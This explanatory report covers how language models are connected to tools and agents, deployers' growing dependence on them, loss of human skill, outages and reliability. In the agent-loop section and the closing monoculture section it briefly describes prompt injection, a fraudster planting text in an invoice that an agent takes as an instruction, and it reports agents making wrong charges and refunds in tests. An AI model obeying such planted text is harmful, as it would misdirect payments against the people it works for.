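# Dependence, lock-in and feedback loops in tool-connected language model deployments

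## How language models are connected to software and work

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing and computer code to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Most people first used these models as chatbots, where the model writes an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Organisations now also connect models directly to other software, such as databases, email, code repositories or payment systems. In such a tool-connected deployment, the model can read from or act on that software, for example by searching a company's files, sending an email, changing a program or moving money.

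Such a deployment usually involves two parties. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer, which may be a bank, a hospital or a ministry, builds the model into its own product or work. The deployer's software sends text over the internet to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. The provider runs the model on its computers, returns the output and charges per token.

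A deployer that uses a model through an API never holds a copy of it, so the provider can change the model or switch it off for every customer at once. Customers in any industry can pay to use the API. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a single model can therefore end up in many unrelated applications, possibly including safety-critical ones. Some deployers instead download a published model and run it on their own machines, which makes them their own provider.

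### One tool call

Take an accounts office that pays suppliers. Before it pays an invoice, someone has to check that the company really ordered the goods, and the office would like a model to do the checking and pay the bills that pass. A model alone cannot look up an order or pay anyone, because all it does is produce text. The way round this is the tool call. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as "find order" or "release payment", which the model can request by name. One call goes like this:

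1. The office's software sends the model the text of an invoice, say £1,260 for paper under order number 4471. It adds the office's instructions and a list of tools, with a line on what each tool does and what inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the tool's name ("find order") and the input (4471). This is still only text.
3. The office's software recognises the format and runs the search on the order database.
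4. The software adds the result to the conversation as text: forty boxes of paper, £1,200, plus £60 for delivery.
5. The model continues from there, with the result now part of its input.

The model has no direct access to the database. It can change things in the world only through the third step, and this is where the deployer can set limits. The software can refuse any payment above a certain sum, or hold a request until a person approves it. The list of tools also limits what the model can do. Stein (2026) calls the set of actions a system can take its action space, and argues in *How are AI agents used?* that tools define it. Without a "release payment" tool, or a more general tool that could do the same job, a model that is wrong about an invoice cannot move any money.

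### The agent's loop

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task is done. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code around the model. The harness assembles the input, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and starts the next round without needing a person to direct it.

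In the accounts office, the harness gives the model the morning's first invoice, for £1,260. The model requests the order, finds that the amounts match, requests the payment, and moves to the next invoice. This one is for £1,860, but the order was for £1,260. Conventional accounting software can also match invoices to orders, but somebody must write a rule in advance for each kind of mismatch, and a clerk handles whatever the rules do not cover. The agent can request the delivery record, find that the warehouse accepted twenty extra boxes, and draft an email to the manager who signed for them, without anyone having specified those steps in advance.

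This flexibility is the main reason to use an agent, but it also creates risks. Each result stays in the text that later steps build on, so a figure misread in the second step can carry through to the tenth. The invoices also come from outside the firm, so a fraudster can insert a sentence that the model mistakes for an instruction from the office. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Stein observes that an agent can act on such an instruction only if it has the tools to do so.

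### A common plug

Until recently, a developer who wanted to connect a model to a calendar, a database and a payment service had to write three connectors, and write them again for the next model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic released in November 2024, removes much of this work. The owner of a system, or anyone else with access to it, writes a small program called an MCP server that offers one or more tools in a standard form. Any agent that supports the protocol can use them. *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the protocol to a universal plug.

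Connecting four agents to ten systems could take up to forty separate connectors without the protocol. With it, each agent supports the standard once and each system gets one server, so developers build only fourteen pieces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all support the protocol. Volunteers often build servers before the companies offer their own connections. One developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their products.

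### Three depths of connection

Two offices can use the same model with the same tools and still hand over very different amounts of control, depending on where in the process a person is involved.

At the shallowest level of connection, the model only gives advice. For example, it reports that an invoice matches its order, and a clerk opens the bank's software and makes the payment. The model can affect the payment only by influencing the clerk. That influence can matter a good deal if the clerk has stopped checking, but a person still carries out every action.

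At the next level of integration, the model acts with a person's approval. The agent prepares the payment, which goes through once the clerk has seen a summary and approved it. This check is less useful when the clerk has less time. Sixty requests in an eight-hour day leave eight minutes for each, but 960 leave only thirty seconds, which is enough time to read the summary but not to open the order.

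At the deepest level, the agent acts without approval. It releases the payment, and people find out only if they check the accounts afterwards. The model can change anything its tools can change, as fast as the software runs, including in ways that nobody can reverse. Many deployers combine levels, for example by letting an agent pay bills under £500 on its own and sending larger ones to a clerk.

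Tools alone do not determine how deeply a model is connected to software and work. Stein points out that autonomy, the ability to carry on without outside direction, depends on how the deployer configures the system. The coding agent Claude Code, for instance, can ask for permission before risky steps or run in a mode that skips these requests. In a 2025 survey that Stein cites, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployers typically let their agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

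### What 177,000 tools can do

Providers and deployers publish little about what their agents are connected to, so Stein studied MCP servers, the software that connects models to tools. Stein searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, Stein used a language model to filter out entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all from between November 2024 and February 2026.

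The same model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a hundred items, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, the study matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two large software registries.

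| Class of tool | In the accounts office | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read an invoice, find an order | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Calculate a discrepancy | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Release a payment, send an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Nearly two thirds of the published tools only read or reason, but most downloads are of action tools, which change things. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, account for most of the shift.

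These percentages deserve some caution because they are based on downloads, which don't measure how often agents call a tool. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server that people install mainly to read files still adds to the action count if it can edit them. On one of the two registries, thirteen servers account for 79% of all downloads, so a few popular browser and computer tools could shift the whole trend. Stein acknowledges that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, rather than what runs in daily production. The data also leave out the private connectors that companies build for themselves. The direction of the change is probably right, since it is large and also appears among the commercial servers, but the 65% figure does not measure the share of what agents do.

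The study measured stakes with a scale from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers in each occupation rate how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money, and the study treats a score above 75 out of 100 as high. The study doesn't report a total for high-stakes tools, but most action tools support occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration, and relatively few support those at the top. There are servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents, but even in high-stakes occupations the tools tend to cover less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images rather than authorise prescriptions.

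Finance is the exception, with more action tools than expected given its stakes. The number of servers that can execute payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers grew at roughly the same rate as tools overall.

The scale's exact numbers matter less than its failure to account for where a tool is installed. It rates occupations, so a tool for editing files or running commands gets a middling score everywhere. That score is about right for a laptop, but the same tool could do far more harm on the computers that run a hospital or an electricity grid. Public download records don't show which kind of computer a tool is installed on.

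### How many organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares for any single part of the business were much lower, ranging from 12% in information technology to 3% in manufacturing.

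National statistics, which cover AI in general, show shallower use. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of firms with ten or more staff used some form of AI and 18% used large language models. Only a tenth of the firms using AI described their use as extensive, or roughly 3–4% of all firms of that size. In the United States, the Census Bureau paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

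Surveys of executives give far higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The ONS attributes such gaps partly to what the surveys ask, since executives asked whether their firm uses any AI will say yes more often than people asked about a particular function. Neither kind of survey shows how many firms let a model take actions.

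The evidence on that point is thinner. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the trade publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said they already let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. The figure was 75% in July. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so part of the fall may reflect who answered. Even the lower figure, which combines current use with plans, suggests that it is no longer unusual for firms that use agents to let them act without approval.

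Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers should keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a deployed model at short notice if it proves too risky. They add in a footnote that people should avoid uses in which a quick roll-back would itself be dangerous, unless robust safeguards are in place. But few deployers set out to create such a use. An accounts office that automates its invoices can at first go back to paying them by hand. Then the clerk who matched the invoices moves to another job, and the office comes to depend on the agent. Its bank and suppliers install their own agents, perhaps running on the same model, and elsewhere a similar agent takes over work where a mistake could kill people. Each of these decisions can be sensible for the organisation that makes it, but ordinary, useful deployments could together create a dependence that people can no longer safely reverse.

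## Dependence on a model and the loss of human skill

A deployer depends on a model to the extent that it would lose out if the model disappeared. The size of the loss turns on the fallback, meaning whatever would do the work instead: people, older software or another model. Write M(T) for the value of the work over a period of length T with the model running, and F(T) for its value over the same period with the best available fallback. Dependence over an absence of that length is then:

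D(T) = M(T) − F(T)

Both values are net of running costs, and they need not be in money. A hospital might count patients treated.

Dependence, as defined here, is separate from how often people use the model. Staff may play with an image generator every day and lose nothing by giving it up, while an emergency call handler may need a translation model twice a year and depend on it heavily both times. Dependence also differs from trust, which is the belief that the output is right. A clerk can distrust an invoice agent and reread every match it makes, yet still be unable to get through the day's invoices alone. Lock-in is also separate from dependence. An office with plenty of trained clerks could do without its agent for a week, but keep a mediocre model for years because switching to a better one costs too much.

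### The same use, three times the dependence

Suppose the agent in the accounts office handles 300 invoices a day. Each invoice paid on time is worth £4 to the office, in discounts kept and late fees avoided, after running costs. In the first year, six clerks who have moved to other duties still know how to match an invoice to an order. The office can call them back, and each can settle 40 invoices a day. By the third year, three have left and the office has not replaced them.

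| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent settles per day | 300 | 300 |
| Clerks who can do the matching | 6 | 3 |
| Invoices the clerks could settle per day | 240 | 120 |
| Shortfall without the agent | 60 | 180 |
| Dependence per day of absence | £240 | £720 |

The agent does the same work in both years, so a log of its activity would show no change. Dependence tripled after half the clerks left because it is the difference between two numbers, and that difference was small at first.

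The loss also depends on how long the agent is unavailable. If it stops for an hour, the office probably loses nothing, since the invoices can wait until the afternoon. If it stops for twenty working days, the third-year office has time to hire. Suppose it finds three temporary clerks who need ten days to learn the job. It then loses £720 a day for ten days and £240 a day for the next ten, a total of £9,600. An office that kept its six clerks loses £4,800. The third-year office's dependence is therefore double that of the other office, rather than triple, because it had time to hire and train replacements.

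Access to a rival model would reduce an office's dependence on its current model more than any number of clerks would. If the office can redirect its invoices to another provider within the hour, it hardly depends on the first model. It still depends on having some model, which will become apparent if both fail at once.

### Where dependence builds up

In daily operations, dependence builds up through small conveniences. Staff stop updating the spreadsheet of open orders because the agent can look orders up, and soon the agent's log is the only record of which invoices are waiting. When the agent stops, the clerks first have to work out what it had already done. An office can usually fix this within days by keeping its own records again.

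People's skills take longer to rebuild. Clerks who no longer match invoices become slower at it and forget which suppliers tend to overcharge. If all six clerks had stayed but could each match only 25 invoices a day for lack of practice, the shortfall would be 150 invoices a day, almost as large as if three of them had left.

Institutions become more dependent when they change staffing, deadlines and budgets on the assumption that the model will be available. Managers cut the clerks' posts and spend the savings elsewhere. The office might also promise to pay suppliers within five days in return for lower prices, which could raise the cost of a late invoice from £4 to £8. With three clerks left, dependence would double again, to £1,440 a day, although neither the agent nor the clerks had changed. These decisions are the hardest to undo because reversing them requires a new budget, hiring and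 new terms with suppliers.

### What happens when access stops

Usage data alone cannot show how much people depend on a model, because people who use one differ from people who don't, and they choose which tasks to use it for. A sudden loss of access avoids much of this problem by creating what economists call a natural experiment. Users don't time outages to suit their workload, so researchers can compare what happens during an outage with what happens at similar times when the model is running.

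Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study the stock market. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for those owned largely by institutions that hold shares only briefly. This pattern is consistent with professionals using ChatGPT to digest announcements quickly.

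Private investors reacted about as strongly. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared each five-minute interval of 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Across 2,340 stocks, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

Neither percentage measures the value that investors lost. In the second study, share prices became about 9% less volatile during outages and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly, so the market may even have worked better with less of this trading. Some investors may have traded later or opened another chatbot. Cheng says in Lee's article that big institutions use several models, so the failure of one is unlikely to shut down a market. Switching between models makes the overall effect of AI on trading harder to measure, but it also keeps dependence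 on any one model low.

A national ban over privacy concerns took effect in Italy on 1 April 2023 and cut programmers off from ChatGPT for longer than an outage would. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared them with programmers in other countries and found that their productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which tracked hour by hour how likely programmers were to release finished software on GitHub, found no difference between Italy and the comparison countries on the day of the announcement or over the following weekend. One explanation it offers is that people working from home could easily set up a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology,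 stayed available during the ban. The 8.7% drop is therefore the effect of losing one early chatbot when close substitutes were available within minutes, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of losing the coding agents of 2026.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) catalogues 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI models and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. It compares them with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which traders run automated programs, or bots, that profit from such things as price gaps between exchanges. Each new bot leaves a dated record when its owner releases it. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new bot fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after, and 123% on the third day after the outage.

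The 95% confidence interval for the day of the outage runs from 0.49 to 0.92, so the drop could be modest or severe, and the later rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, a total shortfall of about 60% of one normal day's output. The same traders kept releasing other kinds of program at close to the usual rate, so they hadn't just taken the day off. But the blockchain doesn't show which AI tool each trader uses, or who switched to another during an outage.

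Bots that were already running carried on as before during outages, with one common type of trade at 99% of its normal rate. A bot has to act within milliseconds and a request to a model takes seconds, so traders use models to write the bots but not to make trades. The invoice agent, by contrast, uses the model for every payment, so payments stop when the model is unavailable. If the office had asked the model to write matching rules for ordinary software to run, an outage would delay new rules but not the day's payments.

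Using a model can even improve people's ability to work without it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned its methods.

These absences were all short, and in most of them people could wait or find a substitute. They show that losing a model changes people's work within hours or days. An organisation that had let its trained staff go could fare much worse over a year.

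### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from medicine and concerns image-recognition software rather than language models. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

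The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when it is off. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their original rate. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both figures. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who did not work on the study, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

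A Norwegian trial with a better design found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better than their initial one.

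The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any lapse in their attention may have worn off. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though the studies counted different growths.

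Other medical evidence is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary by Pedersen and colleagues on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic. It reports that detection without software held up over the study's three years, but adds that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway.

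In all these studies the doctors kept practising, because they held the instrument and watched the screen throughout while the software only highlighted things for them. An agent that takes over a whole task leaves people with no practice at it, so skills could fade faster in an accounts office that uses such an agent than in these clinics.

### Skills that nobody learns

A workforce can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it, if experienced people retire and their successors never learned it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, mostly junior. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. One group had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with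 the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the four people who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the keener learners were the ones who asked conceptual questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap would last for months, or whether people who use AI at work every day would eventually catch up.

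Later studies found similar results, but their evidence of cause is weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles in three rounds and offered AI help only in the second. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round, though some of them may have been struggling already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI doing their practice for them improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite student competitions.

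Better evidence will be hard to get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the largest records of AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants. None of these studies has followed a profession until its trained members retired.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

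People have lost skills to machines before without disaster. Many adults would struggle with long division and many drivers cannot read a map, yet few would give up calculators or satellite navigation to get those skills back. The same is probably true of many skills people will lose because of AI, such as typing in invoice numbers quickly.

However, people can easily do without these older tools or notice their errors. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and it is easy to replace if it breaks. A driver whose navigation fails can follow the road signs, and usually notices a wrong turn before long. A wrong payment, by contrast, may look normal for months. Cheng observes in Lee's article that schools still teach arithmetic because someone who doesn't understand the logic may not notice a mistake.

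Losing a skill matters if people need it to check the model or to replace it. Shen and Tamkin argue that, in programming, remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code, but people who check that code will still have to read it, find its errors and understand the ideas behind it. The trial's largest gap was in finding errors, which checking requires.

In the accounts office, one experienced clerk could redo 30 of the agent's 300 invoices by hand each day. If the agent began to get one invoice in twenty wrong, the clerk would have a 79% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. A clerk who was out of practice and recognised only half the errors would have a 53% chance. Replacing the agent entirely would take eight well-practised clerks. The office can easily afford one clerk to check invoices, but keeping eight in reserve would use up much of what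 the agent saves, so a manager under pressure to cut costs will probably lay most of them off.

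## Outages, errors and failures shared by many users

A model service can fail its deployer in three ways. It can be down, so that requests return an error message or nothing. It can be running but give a wrong answer. Its behaviour can also change after an update, so that instructions that used to work produce different results.

In the accounts office, an outage stops invoice processing, and the clerks notice within minutes. A wrong match sends a supplier the wrong amount, and perhaps nobody notices until an audit. After an update, the agent might start rejecting every invoice that lists delivery separately, although neither the office's instructions nor its invoices have changed.

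Outages are the easiest of these failures to detect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft's generative AI services, including the one that sells access to OpenAI's models. Roughly half of the severe incidents were slow or degraded service, 36% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid output. Engineers or customers, rather than monitoring software, reported 38% of all incidents at these services, compared with 14% at Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitoring software mostly tracks measures such as error rates and response times, which look normal when a model promptly returns a wrong answer. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, which probably explains some of the gap too.

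### What an outage costs

The expected cost of a year's outages is:

C = H × L + R

H is the number of hours the service is down when the deployer needs it, L is the loss per hour, and R is the year's cost of recovery. Recovery includes finding out what the agent had finished, clearing the backlog and correcting anything it did twice.

Availability is the share of time that a service works. At 99.5% availability, a service is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 44 hours. The accounts office is open for 2,000 hours a year, so if outages are spread evenly, ten hours of downtime fall within its opening hours. With three trained clerks left, the office loses £720 for each day without the agent, or £90 an hour. Ten hours cost £900, and if recovery adds £600, the total is £1,500 a year. A fourth clerk would cost far more, so the office has no financial reason to keep one for outages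 of this kind.

The formula gives equal weight to every hour of an outage, but the harm is rarely spread so evenly. Ten one-hour stops may do the office almost no harm, while a single ten-hour stop could push many invoices past their due dates. For an emergency call centre, the first few minutes may be the most harmful.

The table lists availability figures published by the providers themselves. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected all but one of them in early September 2026. The other is an earlier figure from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

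| Service | 90 days to | Availability | Hours down per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | early September 2026 | 99.94% | 5 |
| ChatGPT | early September 2026 | 99.64% | 32 |
| Claude API | early September 2026 | 99.5% | 44 |
| Claude website | early September 2026 | 99.4% | 53 |
| Claude API | late April 2026 | 99.05% | 83 |

These are averages over many models and customers, so a particular deployer may have done better or worse. Uptime Institute considers the April figure substandard for business software.

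User complaints suggest that disruption has become more common. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, there were six such days across four apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. But complaints also rise with the number of users, so the increase doesn't prove that the services became less reliable.

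### Backups that fail together

Suppose the office signs up with a second provider, also available 99.5% of the time. If the two services fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that they share, such as a data centre that both rent. That alone takes both down for about 4.4 hours a year. The remaining downtime still overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes, so the total is about four and a half hours, or 21 times the figure for independent services. Where u is the share of time each service is down and s is the shared part of that downtime:

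Share of time both are down = su + ((1 − s)u)²

Since u is small, its square is tiny, so the shared part makes up nearly all of the total. A third provider would not help much if the same cause affects it too. The sum also leaves out the time the office needs to switch providers. If someone needs 15 minutes to redirect the invoices each time, twenty outages a year add another five hours.

Nobody outside the providers knows what share of failures affects many users at once. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 on Microsoft's platform for running models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers, and about 20% were infrastructure failures such as faulty machines. About 96% affected only one endpoint, an address at which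 a deployed model receives requests.

So most failures seem to stay local. But the incidents all had a severity of 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the worst, and the largest failures are probably the most likely to hit many endpoints at once. One company's records also can't show which causes it shares with its competitors.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of each other. The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

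| Company | Problems began | Problems ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok) | about 6:30 a.m. | about 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., incident closed at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Anthropic's problems affected its website, API and coding agent, so both deployers and chatbot users lost access. SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", unnamed companies that rent computing capacity from it. OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors after the first fix. Some Gemini users also complained, but Google listed no incident.

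The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok have each now given a cause for their outages, though Anthropic's is vague, and nobody has confirmed that the three outages shared a cause. On 3 September, SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis data centre in a post quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned an infrastructure issue the same day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Notebookcheck and Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, both wrote on 4 September that none of the companies had given a cause, but this was already out of date.

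Claude and Grok are the most likely pair to have shared a cause. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. Anthropic may therefore have been one of the partners, but it also uses other companies' data centres and has not said which infrastructure failed.

OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later. The company attributed it to a routing error, though some people on X suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that morning, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its systems were working normally.

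Coincidence is more plausible than it first seems. Notebookcheck counted 55 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July and August, nearly one a day. At that rate, the chance of OpenAI logging a new incident in any given three and a half hours is about one in eight. ChatGPT was down for less than eight hours in 90 days, so most of those incidents must have been minor, and the chance of a large one was lower.

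Disruption for deployers could outlast the providers' own incidents. Duke University's IT department, which posts notices about Claude and OpenAI services for staff and students, marked the OpenAI problem as resolved at 11:33 a.m. Pacific time, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). That was more than an hour and a half after OpenAI closed its incident.

None of these reports estimates the outage's financial cost. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime leads to lost revenue, idle staff and breached service agreements, but gave no figure. A sound estimate would need the hourly loss at thousands of deployers and would have to separate lost work from postponed work.

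Both Notebookcheck and Cornelißen recommend keeping a smaller model on one's own hardware for use during outages. This fallback doesn't share a data centre with the provider, but it can also fail. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by people running open models themselves, and found that the main difficulties lay in the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than in the models. An office could run into these problems if it first starts its local model during an outage.

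### Errors in long tasks

An agent that is available can still make mistakes, and small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one bad step spoils the result, a 20-step task succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%, and a 100-step task about 37%. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

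These calculations assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, success over 20 steps rises to about 90%. Errors can also cluster in a few difficult tasks, so more of the other tasks succeed. In the accounts office, a smudged invoice might cause five errors in a row, but only that invoice would fail.

Better models make fewer errors but aren't always dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which required things like web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and asked the models how confident they were.

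Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in the customer service tasks and barely at all in the general tasks. Models often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. However, newer models were better at judging how often they would be right, and they broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks. The most common violations there were wrong charges and refunds.

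Part of the lag comes from how the study measures consistency. If a model solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². A model that fails all five runs scores 1, while a far more useful model that succeeds in four of them scores 0.36. A model can therefore improve a good deal across many tasks without its average consistency score rising. The customer service test is also small, and the newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic was already running Opus 5 by September. Still, a deployer that wants an agent to work unattended needs the same good result every time, and the models didn't provide it on these tests.

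In the same study, many of the models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, which helps explain why updates cause trouble. An office may spend months finding the wording that suits its current model, and the next version may respond differently to it even if that version is better on average. Some providers let customers stay on an older version for a time, but this only postpones the change. Neither of the Microsoft studies has a separate category for changed behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens. The office can test each new version before using it by running a few hundred old invoices with known correct answers through it.

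### The same mistake in many places

Two offices that use the same model tend to misread the same invoice. A fraudster who finds a sentence that fools one agent can send it to every office that uses that model, whereas a trick that works on one clerk may not work on the next. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every setting that relies on it.

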